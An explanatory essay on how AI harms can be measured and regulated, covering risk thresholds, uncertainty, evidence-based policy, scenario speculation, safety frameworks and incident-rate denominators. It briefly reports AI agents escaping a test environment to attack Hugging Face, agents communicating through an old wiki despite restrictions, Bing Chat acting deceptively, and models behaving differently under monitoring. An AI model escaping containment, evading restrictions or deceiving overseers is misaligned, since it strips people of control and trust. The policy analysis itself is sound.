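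California and New York both exempt incident reports from public records laws and will instead publish anonymised summaries, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. Outside researchers will therefore be able to see how many incidents developers reported, but probably not whether a particular company's thresholds failed to prevent one.

California's most prominent action so far followed the attack on Hugging Face. The state's attorney general opened an investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued the company (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that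 hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had escaped its test environment.

The complaint's title page cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53, although the unfair competition law also lets the state sue over breaches of other statutes. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on a compute threshold, a death toll or the wording of OpenAI's safety framework. A court can consider whether the company's conduct endangered the public, but only after the attack.

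## Catastrophic and novel harms that have no record

Many of the harms that people fear most from AI have never happened, so courts can't examine them as they would a past attack. Critics of measurable criteria often conclude that nobody can measure such harms, but this objection is stronger for some harms than for others. Scientists can sometimes work out the probability of an event that nobody has ever seen. For other events, people can describe what might happen but have no sound way to say how likely it is. There may also be disasters that nobody has thought of.

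### Three degrees of ignorance

No asteroid has wiped out a civilisation in recorded history, yet scientists can estimate how often to expect an impact that could. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) explain the method in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls as energy rises, so they can extrapolate to impacts larger than any on record. They use data from nuclear tests and a few assumptions about physics to estimate how much energy it would take to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. A regulator could apply a numerical limit to asteroid risk without waiting for a catastrophe. The method works because an impact is a purely physical event. Nobody knows of a similar relationship between the frequency of small AI failures and that of large ones.

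In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described a kind of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. A terrorist attack with a weapon designed by AI is an example of this "Knightian uncertainty". Experts can describe such an attack in detail, but their estimates of AI's worst dangers differ widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tournament from late 2022 in which forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The middle half of the AI experts still put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The median among people with strong forecasting records was 0.38%.

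Two experts who give the same percentage may know very different amounts. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates this with a six-sided die. Suppose you have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. Judging by those three, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. The "Belief" in a star counts only the star you have seen, so it is 1/6. The "Plausibility" also counts the three unseen faces, since each could be a star, so it is 4/6. The gap between the two values comes from the faces you haven't seen.

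Lohn applies the same idea to an expert who puts the chance of extinction at 25%. She may have strong evidence on both sides, 25% for and 75% against. Or she may have almost none, 0.1% for and 0.3% against, and the remaining 99.6% is ignorance. The ratio is one to three in both cases, so either could lead her to answer "25%". If a rule tolerates a risk of at most 10%, the risk in the second case is far below the limit when measured by Belief (0.1%) and far above it when measured by Plausibility (99.7%). A regulator would have to choose between the two measures, and that choice determines whether the developer or the public bears the burden of what nobody knows.

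The last degree of ignorance is deep ambiguity, in which people cannot list all the possible harms. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) contrast it with the uncertainty about a new drug. A regulator may not know how often the drug will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like, how to detect it and what usually follows. Medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems needed to count such harms, and AI has few equivalents.

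A measurable criterion needs at least a list of the ways the harm could happen. To check whether P(harm ≥ S) stays below δ, an analyst adds up the probabilities of those ways. If there are five and the analyst knows of three, the total covers only those three, and the analyst can't calculate how much is missing. Defining the harm purely by its outcome, for example as any event involving AI that kills a thousand people, would cover ways that nobody has imagined. But an analyst can't build a risk model for an unknown way, and testers don't know which ability to look for, so the probability would have to come from an expert's overall guess.

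### How little a clean record proves

The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that those flights helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. The nine flights were weak statistical evidence of safety. By the method used earlier for clean test results, they could not rule out a failure rate as high as 28% per flight at 95% confidence.

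The evidence is weaker still for events that would be rare even if the danger were serious. Suppose two analysts disagree about whether the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. The chance of ten years without one is about 90% (0.99¹⁰) under the higher estimate and about 99% under the lower. After ten such years, an observer who initially considered the two estimates equally likely should put the chance that the lower one is right at about 52%, so the decade without a catastrophe barely helps to settle the disagreement.

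The calculation also assumes that the danger stays the same, but developers keep releasing more capable models. A decade without an attack by weak models is little evidence of what stronger ones will make possible. Carpenter and colleagues call the underlying mistake the "Lucretius problem", a term they take from the writer Nassim Taleb. It is the assumption that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

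The absence of past disasters is equally poor evidence that one is coming. Two groups of researchers started from this shortage of data and reached nearly opposite conclusions about regulation.

### The case for waiting for evidence

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that it destroys humanity. They say a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do, but human extinction has no comparable cases. The second is to deduce the probability from a model, but nobody has a reliable model of how AI and society will develop. The third is personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

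A forecaster's track record can't show whether their probability estimate for a rare disaster is accurate. One thought experiment compares a forecaster who always gives the true probability with another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second forecaster says 1% even for a one-in-a-million event, overstating the danger ten-thousandfold. But on most questions the two give identical answers, so telling them apart with 95% confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Estimates of rare disasters could therefore be far too high without anyone finding out.

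The objection is also political, because a government that forbids a company to publish a model limits people's freedom and must give them reasons they can examine. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state should not impose such limits on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They fear that putting a number on the risk hides the lack of reasons. Once officials accept even a 1% chance that billions will die, almost any restriction seems justified, including a halt to AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

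*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) says that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard", because a major law might otherwise do more harm than good. Its seventeen authors, who include Narayanan, wrote during the debate over SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed. They want researchers to study marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines.

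They recommend acting rather than waiting passively. They call for more transparency from developers, suggest a registry of capable models, and want a system of early warnings from laboratory tests and reports of misuse. They also propose a blueprint that matches possible future conditions, such as a specific dangerous ability, to policy responses, as an if-then commitment does.

A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asks how they can say that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" the risk if nobody can estimate it. That claim has no track record behind it either. The reader adds that a policy should work well whether the risk is high or negligible. The objection weakens their prediction about restrictions more than their political argument, since one can be unsure of the risk with or without restrictions and still think that whoever limits other people's freedom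 owes them an explanation. But under that principle, if a decision not to act turns out to be wrong, the harm falls on people who never agreed to the danger.

### The case for rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues accept that evidence is indispensable, but they object to demanding such strong evidence that governments neglect whatever is hard to study. For example, researchers can easily count a chatbot's openly racist statements, but they have more trouble detecting subtle bias in the words it associates with different groups. A government that acts only on strong evidence will tend to deal with the open racism and overlook the subtle bias.

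Companies also control much of the evidence. In 2023, users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat was sometimes deceptive or threatening. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Developers may have reason not to write down what they know, since lawyers commonly warn companies that an engineer's email about a hazard could help an opponent in court. Unless the law requires records, the evidence that critics of regulation ask for may never exist.

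As a warning from history, Casper and colleagues note that a cancer doctor told the US Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and that similar arguments later delayed action on climate change. They also note that five of Bommasani's co-authors had for-profit ties that the article did not disclose. The article later acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. This history is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it cannot show that a particular request for evidence is unreasonable. Tobacco had already killed many people by 1965, whereas the AI catastrophes in dispute have not occurred.

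Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is about process. They concede that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing knowledge.

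If a government fears that AI models will soon help people make biological weapons, it could ban the release of every model above some level of computing power. If the fear is mistaken, the public loses useful products and gains nothing. The government could instead require developers to register those models and report their test results. Some companies would do unnecessary paperwork if the fear is mistaken, but officials would learn about the danger sooner if it is correct.

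The paper lists fifteen measures of this kind. Some create information. These include model registration, risk assessments by the developer and by outsiders, reports on how people use a model, and incident reports. Others make the information harder to hide or ignore, for example by protecting whistleblowers and letting courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its rivals. The EU Code and California's SB 53 have since adopted versions of several of these measures.

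Casper and colleagues are probably right that a registration form is a very small burden, but some of their other measures require more. An independent assessment, for example, takes skilled people, time and access to the model. Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to carry out the most burdensome measures. They also respond to the worry that process rules will lead to stricter ones, arguing that this would happen only if the information those rules produced persuaded policymakers.

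A weakness of that answer is that a report can't stop a disaster unless somebody acts on it. Process rules can reveal warning signs, such as a model that helps a tester past an obstacle in making a weapon, but officials may then argue for months about whether the sign is serious enough. The blueprint that Bommasani and colleagues propose would help by settling in advance which findings lead to which response. The two sides' proposals are therefore more compatible than their rhetoric suggests, though Casper and colleagues complain that the milestones leading to the blueprint are too vague to use.

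### Where the sceptics stand now

Narayanan and Kapoor have since moved closer to their critics on process rules. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they support "evidence-seeking policies" and say governments should judge any AI policy partly by how much they learn from it. They also favour incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and more transparency, which they expect to help however AI develops.

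They see no such middle ground on restrictions, because a defence against one danger can worsen another. If the main threat is a superintelligent system that escapes human control, it makes sense to keep powerful AI in a few closely watched hands. If the main threat is people misusing ordinary AI, they argue, society is safer when many defenders have it. Freely available models would help against misuse but could be disastrous if the main threat is loss of control, and a compromise might protect against neither.

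*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, defines an intervention as extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedures. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification must be. The paper treats voluntary tests before release as fairly mild. Licences for every powerful model would be much harder to justify, especially since the paper puts freely available models at most a few months behind the best closed ones.

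The essay's alternative is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments could help hospitals and power companies find their security flaws, or screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully. Such measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI, so governments don't have to estimate AI's share of the danger first. The essay's main precedent is the internet. Society survived the new kinds of attack it brought without restricting access to computers, but only after a period in which teenagers could bring down major websites. That precedent is less reassuring for a pandemic, which could kill millions before defences caught up.

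By September 2026, the record had begun to include loss-of-control incidents. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) discuss the attack on Hugging Face and other cases, including OpenAI agents that used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions. They present their view as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. Regulators can study such incidents to learn how a loss of control begins, but not how often one would end in mass deaths, so the most important probability remains as uncertain as before.

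### The precautionary principle

People who want early restrictions often appeal to the precautionary principle. A well-known version, in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, states that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever introduces a new technology and would keep it off the market until they show it is safe.

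The standard criticism, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has done most to develop, is that precautions carry their own risks. A government that delays a powerful AI model may prevent an attack but may also delay a medicine the model would have helped discover. If every possible harm is a reason not to act, the strong principle forbids both releasing the model and holding it back. In practice, people apply it only to the danger they have in mind.

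Narayanan and Kapoor make a specific version of this criticism in *AI as Normal Technology*. If governments allowed only a few companies to build powerful models, thousands of products would depend on the same few systems, and an attacker who found a flaw in one could exploit it in every product built on it. Computer worms spread in a similar way in the 2000s, when so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Fewer researchers would also have the deep access to models that safety work requires.

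The criticism is convincing against a general ban on risky technology, but it is much weaker against the Rio version, which requires only that uncertainty not be an excuse for inaction and that measures be cost-effective. It also doesn't account for the fact that a government can end an unnecessary three-month delay, whereas nobody can undo a pandemic. This is a reason to prefer short delays in which testers learn something to permanent bans, and it is strongest when the feared harm is irreversible and waiting would do little harm. But it doesn't establish how improbable a danger must be before a regulator can ignore it. A precautionary rule needs such a cut-off, because otherwise anyone could block a technology by telling a frightening story.

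In "Algorithmic Black Swans" (2023), the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that proposals such as the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, mainly targeted immediate harms and neglected larger, longer-term ones. The title borrows Taleb's term for extreme events that almost nobody expects. Kolt proposes "algorithmic preparedness", a set of principles for writing rules with such events in mind. Preparing for events that nobody has imagined is difficult, so the first step must be to imagine a wider range of them.

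### Scenario writers and underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues propose an institution for doing this. They sort catastrophic events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that only God knows (*solus Deus scit*). An event can move from the unimagined group to the imagined one, and from there to the observed one, but never back. Waiting for history would eventually reveal many of the unimagined disasters, but only after they had done terrible harm. They call deliberately imagining such disasters beforehand "dark speculation."

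Their model is an exercise the US government already runs for terrorism insurance. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive material over Atlanta. The Treasury's instructions to insurers specify the street corner, time of day and wind direction. Insurers must estimate what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. No such attack has happened, but an insurer can look up which buildings it covers in the affected area.

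The proposed process works in rounds:

1. An agency, which could be public or private, writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe, with the people, machines and decisions that lead to it.
2. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely the story is and how much damage it would cause.
3. The underwriters also revise their estimates for disasters that have really happened.
4. The agency combines both sets of estimates, publishes the total along with the story, and starts again with a new one.

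The stories have to be specific. Carpenter and colleagues contrast them with the vague questions typical of prediction markets, such as whether a terrorist attack will occur in Paris by a certain date. A good story also contains at least one decision that could have prevented the disaster. In their example, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a poison and then attacks the New York subway. If the AI company had noticed the terrorist's questions and alerted the police, officers could have checked laboratories for the ingredients. This suggests a safeguard even if nobody trusts the probability assigned to the story.

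Separating the writers from the underwriters is meant to keep fear from distorting the estimates. Someone who has spent weeks inventing a catastrophe may come to find it likely, while an underwriter who had no part in inventing it can call it nearly impossible. This works only if the underwriters stay calm. Carpenter and colleagues show that if the underwriters panic too, a single inflated estimate can push the total over a "red line" at which a regulator would halt a technology. An analyst who had never considered the scenario would have avoided that mistake. The risk is greatest in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to offset a bad one.

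### The loss process and a small example

The mathematics comes from insurance. Total losses up to time t are

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t) = ΣZᵢ

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far and Zᵢ is the loss from each. The basic model assumes that catastrophes arrive at random at a steady average rate, λ, and that one catastrophe does not make the next more or less likely. If the average loss is ξ, the expected loss per year is λ × ξ. Carpenter and colleagues then extend the model to include gradual changes, but the speculation deals only with sudden disasters, so slow harms stay outside it.

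They compare this process with an analyst who does not speculate systematically and notices only a share, π, of each imagined risk. For each risk, that analyst's estimate differs from the full one by

(π − 1) × λ × ξ

Since π is less than one, the difference is negative. The table applies the formula to invented figures for AI agents that manage computer systems.

| Event | Average number per year | Loss per event | Expected yearly loss | Share noticed without speculation (π) |
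|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data breach (observed) | 2 | $50 million | $100 million | 100% |
| Hospital network shut down (imagined) | 1 in 50 | $10 billion | $200 million | 50% |
| Power grid disabled (imagined) | 1 in 200 | $40 billion | $200 million | 10% |

One analyst counts all three risks in full, speculation included, and gets an expected loss of $500 million a year. The other counts all of the first risk, half of the second and a tenth of the third, and gets $220 million. The formula gives the same $280 million difference: (0.5 − 1) × 200 + (0.1 − 1) × 200 = −280. If a rule capped the expected loss at $400 million a year, only the first estimate would exceed the cap.

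The ordinary analyst also underestimates how much losses could vary. If every event of one type causes the same loss, that type adds λ × ξ² to the variance of yearly losses. The two imagined disasters have equal expected losses, but the power failure adds four times as much variance as the hospital shutdown because it is rarer and larger. The standard deviation of yearly losses is about $3.2 billion with the imagined disasters included and $1.3 billion without them. An insurer that relied on the smaller figure could easily set aside too little money.

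The total depends on the underwriters' probability estimates. If they had put the power failure at 1 in 2,000 per year instead of 1 in 200, the total would be $320 million, which is within the limit. If they had put it at 1 in 20 out of alarm, that scenario alone would add $2 billion a year. A fourth danger that nobody has imagined, with a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 and a loss of $1 trillion, would add $1 billion a year to the true expected loss, and neither analyst would know. Speculation can make the estimate more complete, but nobody can tell how much is still missing.

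### What the model assumes

The formula for the gap measures the ordinary analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate, not against the truth, so it mostly restates the fact that leaving items out of a sum makes the sum smaller. Carpenter and colleagues allow for mistakes by the underwriters but assume that these cancel out on average. Nothing guarantees this for events that have never happened. Experts who share fears or blind spots may all err in the same direction, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect of people who forecast AI catastrophes.

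The terrorism exercise offers less support for the proposal than it first seems to, because insurers mainly estimate how much they would lose in an attack and do not estimate how likely the attack is. The proposal also requires an estimate of likelihood, which is harder to produce than a loss estimate and is where Knightian uncertainty lies.

Some of the model's results are still useful. Speculation helps most in the early rounds, and when ordinary analysts would notice little without it. The agency should continue as long as another round is worth more than it costs, counting both better estimates and any safeguards the story suggests. If new dangers keep appearing, it may never have a reason to stop.

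Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Real attacks may come in clusters after someone discovers a new technique, and a power grid failure can spread to transport and finance. Scenario writers may favour dramatic stories or dangers they already understand, which is a reason to use several different teams. Analysts who have worked through dozens of disasters may become overconfident about the ones they have missed. A horrifying story should not automatically lead to the strictest response, since people would try to limit the damage if it came true.

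Criminals could also learn from published scenarios, and an AI system working against its developers might use them to choose a harm that no one had written about. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios secret, although this would make it harder for experts to share and improve them. They have not shown that the process improves decisions, and they say the best way to find out is to try it.

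## Harms that no single test or number captures

People can already name many harms from AI, and some are happening now. A limit on what one model can do may still fail to cover them, for reasons other than rarity or deep ambiguity.

Several models together can do what none would do alone. A criminal could ask a capable, well-guarded model to write the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a hacking tool, then have a weaker model without safeguards assemble them. Both models could pass their individual tests. In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) warns that a family of models could exceed a limit on catastrophic risk even though each model stays below it.

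Other harms come at the end of a long causal chain. Suppose a new model impresses two rival governments, and they race to build AI-assisted cyberweapons. Five years later, one of these weapons disables power grids in several countries. The model's developer contributed to the blackouts, but no test before release could have measured that contribution, because it depended on what the governments later decided.

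Harm can also build up too slowly to trigger a limit. Suppose AI-written misinformation lowers the share of people who trust election results by one percentage point a year. A rule triggered only by a five-point fall in a single year would never apply, even after trust had fallen by twenty points.

Injuries to rights and dignity are hard to measure because they have no common unit. If facial recognition software confuses an innocent man with a suspect and the police arrest him in front of his children, his lost wages can be added up, but nobody can calculate how many burglars the software would have to catch to make up for his humiliation.

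### Safety frameworks as measuring instruments

Social scientists use measurement models to estimate things they cannot observe directly, such as a person's risk of reoffending, which they may estimate from criminal history and drug use. Kasirzadeh reads Anthropic's first safety framework, version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), as a measurement model in which catastrophic risk is the unobserved quantity. The observable evidence includes an AI model's capabilities, its results on dangerous tasks, the setting in which people will use it, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

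Anthropic combined this evidence into an AI Safety Level (ASL), loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. ASL-1 covered narrow systems such as chess programs, and ASL-2 covered the general-purpose models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that posed a substantial risk of helping with weapons of mass destruction or had a basic ability to replicate themselves. Anthropic had not yet worked out the details of ASL-4 and above. The levels rank models by danger but do not show how much more dangerous one level is than another.

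Kasirzadeh judges the framework by its reliability and validity. A safety framework is reliable if different evaluators would assign a model the same level, and valid if that level reflects the real danger. A framework can be reliable without being valid, since two teams could agree on ASL-2 simply because both used the same weak test.

She identifies six challenges. Later company frameworks and laws have met some of them in part.

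| Challenge | Problem in version 1.0 | Later developments |
|---|---|---|
| Many models together | The policy assesses models one at a time | Largely unmet: the EU Code and the American laws still centre on individual models |
| Indirect causes | A catastrophe counts only if a model "directly" caused it | Partly met: the EU Code's list of further risks includes the concentration of power |
| Open-ended levels | The highest levels have no clear definition or upper bound | Partly met: the EU Code requires a defined tier above any the model has reached |
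| Unjustified numbers | The policy gives no rigorous reason for its death toll or damage figure | Largely unmet: SB 53 makes developers explain their capability thresholds, which does not justify a death toll |
| Limits of red-teaming | Attackers may be more inventive than testers, who cannot try every use | Partly met: the EU Code sets standards for tests and requires a safety margin |
| Accountability | Nothing ensures that a developer answers for assigning too low a level | Partly met: regulators can impose fines, but Anthropic's 2025 framework limited outside review to procedure |

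For the first two challenges, Kasirzadeh suggests simulating how models interact and tracing complex causal chains. She concedes that such simulations may not reflect the real world well and shouldn't be the only safeguard. Until better tests exist, she would consider a precautionary approach to the higher safety levels, with wider margins, longer testing and a gradual release.

To improve accountability, she proposes tying a developer's financial obligations to the accuracy of its risk classifications. This could work if an incident or an outside test revealed that a risk level had been set too low, but it would be much less useful if the first sign of the mistake were a catastrophe.

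### Who decides how many deaths make a catastrophe

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" as examples of a catastrophe. An attack that killed 500 people would fall well below that scale but could still count as a catastrophe under SB 53, which sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

Kasirzadeh asks why a threshold should be 10,000 deaths rather than 100,000, and who has the authority to choose. A developer has an interest in a high threshold, which could put its model in a lower risk category and spare it stricter oversight. She proposes international working groups of AI researchers, ethicists, economists and policymakers to justify the figures and decide how often to review them.

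Experts can estimate how many people an attack would kill, but they have no special authority to decide how many deaths are enough to count. An elected legislature has a better claim to decide this than a company does. But California's legislature doesn't represent people in other countries who could die because of a Californian company's model.

A dollar threshold also gives less weight to harm in poor countries. If a cyberattack on a dam destroyed 100,000 homes worth $5,000 each, the damage would be $500 million, half of SB 53's property threshold. Destroying only 2,500 homes worth $500,000 each would cause $1.25 billion in damage and exceed the threshold.

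### The legal criticism of risk as a quantity

Kaminski argues in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that treating harms as risks is a choice with consequences. Formal risk analysis multiplies an event's probability by the measurable harm it would do, so harms that people can count tend to take precedence. She cites the legal scholar Daniel Farber, who noted in 2011 that the American nuclear regulator refused to consider terrorist attacks because it could not quantify the risk.

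Risk analysis also adds up effects across a population, which makes it easy to trade one person's injury against other people's benefits. Suppose a welfare office uses an AI system that saves $10 million a year by detecting fraud but wrongly accuses 200 people. If an analyst puts the cost of each false accusation at $5,000, the total harm is $1 million and the system looks worthwhile. It would still look worthwhile at $45,000 each. A law based on rights would start with what the office owes each person it accuses, such as reasons and a hearing, however much the system saves.

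Numbers can also disguise political decisions. Kaminski borrows the term "science charade" from the legal scholar Wendy Wagner for cases when experts present a policy choice as a technical one. For instance, regulators once used a factor of 100 to estimate how carcinogens in food would affect people from the results of animal studies. The figure looked scientific but involved a policy choice. A required fairness score for AI could hide a similar choice, because some lawyers think fairness means treating everyone the same, while others think identical treatment can preserve existing disadvantages.

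Kaminski adds that risk regulation usually involves fixing a technology so that people can use it, rather than considering whether they should use it at all, and that it often leaves victims without compensation. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, makes the related criticism that the concept of risk involves judgements about whose interests matter most and can exclude marginalised groups.

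These criticisms apply more strongly to laws that let a large enough total benefit outweigh a right than to laws that forbid certain conduct. The EU's AI Act, which Fry criticises as risk-based, bans social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. A regulator can enforce a ban on scraping without assigning a value to privacy. However, some of the Act's other bans apply only where a practice causes "significant harm", so somebody must still judge how much harm is significant.

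Numbers can also help protect rights. A rejected job applicant usually can't tell whether software discriminated against her, but comparing rejection rates across thousands of applicants may reveal discrimination. Counting possible violations this way doesn't require weighing them against the employer's savings.

### What existing measures cover

In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) looked for published ways to measure whether AI systems follow eleven ethical principles. They screened 1,618 papers, mostly from computing, and found 791 measures in 257 of them. About 90% of the measures concerned just four of the principles.

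| Principle | Measures | Share of all measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 367 | 46.4% |
| Transparency | 167 | 21.1% |
| Privacy | 112 | 14.2% |
| Trust | 84 | 10.6% |
| The other seven, including dignity, autonomy and sustainability | 79 | 10.0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because 23 measures fall under more than one principle. Most measures apply to the AI model (57%) or its output (43%), and some to both. Only 25% cover how people interact with the output. Few cover the whole system, and most of those concern its energy use or other environmental effects.

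The researchers also sorted the measures by the type of harm they address. The 205 measures they classed under harm to society as a whole all concern either the loss of information, such as explanations that users can't understand, or damage to the environment. None covers political, cultural or socio-economic harm. Almost no paper explained how its measures could track a harm over time, apart from a few on energy and emissions. These measures would therefore do little to detect a slow fall in trust in elections.

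Rismani and colleagues found that only 213 measures (27%) came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. One such criterion is the rule of thumb that a disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most advantaged group's. They also found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component, such as the training data, to harm that users experienced.

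Some measures of dignity exist, such as questionnaires that ask users whether an AI system made them feel less than fully human. These would miss the man the police wrongly arrested, because he never used the software.

The database search ended in August 2023 and focused on systems built for particular applications, so it missed many newer tests of general-purpose models. The number of measures is also a poor guide to their quality, since one good measure of dignity could be more useful than fifty poor ones. The counts show where researchers have concentrated, but they don't prove that the neglected harms can't be measured.

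### Separate measures that nobody adds up

A regulator can set separate requirements for different harms instead of combining them into one figure. It could require hiring software to meet separate standards for accuracy and equal treatment, and require the employer to explain its decisions and hear appeals. If a high score on one standard could not make up for failing another, the employer could not justify discrimination by pointing to the money the software saves.

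Separate standards can still conflict. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 20 of the women have the required licence. Perfectly accurate software would select those 70 people. The women's selection rate would then be only 40% of the men's, which fails the 80% rule. To meet the rule without selecting anyone unlicensed, the employer would have to turn away 25 of the licensed men. The regulator must decide which standard should take priority, or whether the licence is necessary. This is still a value judgement, but it is easier to challenge than one hidden in a combined score.

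### Monitoring after release

Some harms emerge only once people use a system in ordinary life. In March 2026, NIST published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report on how organisations can watch for such problems. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops to divide monitoring into six categories. The table gives one difficulty from the report for each category.

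| Category | Main question | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Monitors often lack correct answers to compare its output with |
| Operational | Does it provide a consistent service? | Records are scattered across many computers |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | Researchers know little about how people and AI systems influence each other |
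| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | A model may behave differently when someone is monitoring it |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | The rules change and differ between places |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Incident records may miss harm spread across thousands of people |

The most important difficulties here involve human factors and large-scale impacts. Months of chatbot use may change one person only slightly, but the combined effect on millions of users could be serious. More detailed records might reveal this pattern but could also expose private conversations. A developer that has published a model's weights, the files that let others run it themselves, may not even know who is using the model.

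Rao and colleagues limited their report to individual AI systems and the components that interact directly with them. They left out societal indicators and broader economic trends, so even their category for large-scale impacts starts from a single system. A government worried about trust in elections would also need to survey the public, and researchers would have to separate AI's influence from that of politicians, newspapers and other sources.

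### Why incident counts need a denominator

Incident reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points to aviation, nuclear power and healthcare as evidence that such reports could help manage the risks of AI. But a count of incidents doesn't show whether AI systems are becoming more dangerous. The number of reports depends on three factors:

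reported incidents = uses × harmful incidents per use × share of incidents reported

If reports of AI incidents double, people may be using the systems twice as much, each use may be twice as dangerous, or journalists may be covering twice as many of the incidents. Santoro (2026) explains in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that to calculate a rate, regulators need a denominator, the number of opportunities for harm. For cars, they can divide crashes by miles driven.

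Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, show how much the denominator can affect a measured rate of harm. They estimated how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm when American users sought support. A language model searched a public database of AI incidents and found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, an apparent sixfold increase in harm.

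Most such conversations never reach the news, so the researchers also made an estimate from published figures on ChatGPT. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had also compared how well different models responded. The researchers assumed that other companies' chatbots had similar users and gave similar responses.

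| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

By this estimate, chatbots became safer per conversation, but the number of harmful responses rose by about 1.6 million because many more people used them. People need the rate to judge whether a safeguard works and the total to plan crisis services. Both figures are uncertain. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for rough margins of error, they found a 59% chance that harm per conversation had fallen while use grew, and a 10% chance that both had risen. In the remaining 32% of cases, they could not classify the trend.

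Driverless cars allow a better check, because California requires companies that test them to report collisions and miles driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the official collision reports with a database of incidents drawn from news coverage. The monthly figures were barely correlated, at 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. From late 2020 to late 2024, the number of incidents in the news stayed roughly flat. The rate per mile appeared to fall, but the data were too noisy to rule out chance.

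In other fields, people must first agree on what to count. Santoro suggests three possible denominators for medical AI. Suppose a hospital records 30 injuries in a year that may involve AI. It could divide them by one million AI outputs, 50,000 decisions in which a doctor considered an AI recommendation, or 10,000 patient visits in which an AI system was active. The rates would be 0.003%, 0.06% and 0.3%. The first rate draws attention to the software and the second to how doctors use it. None of the rates shows that AI caused the injuries. To show that, the hospital would have to compare its patients with similar patients whose doctors did not use AI. Santoro would also require separate rates by race, gender and insurance status, because an average can hide a high rate of harm in one group.

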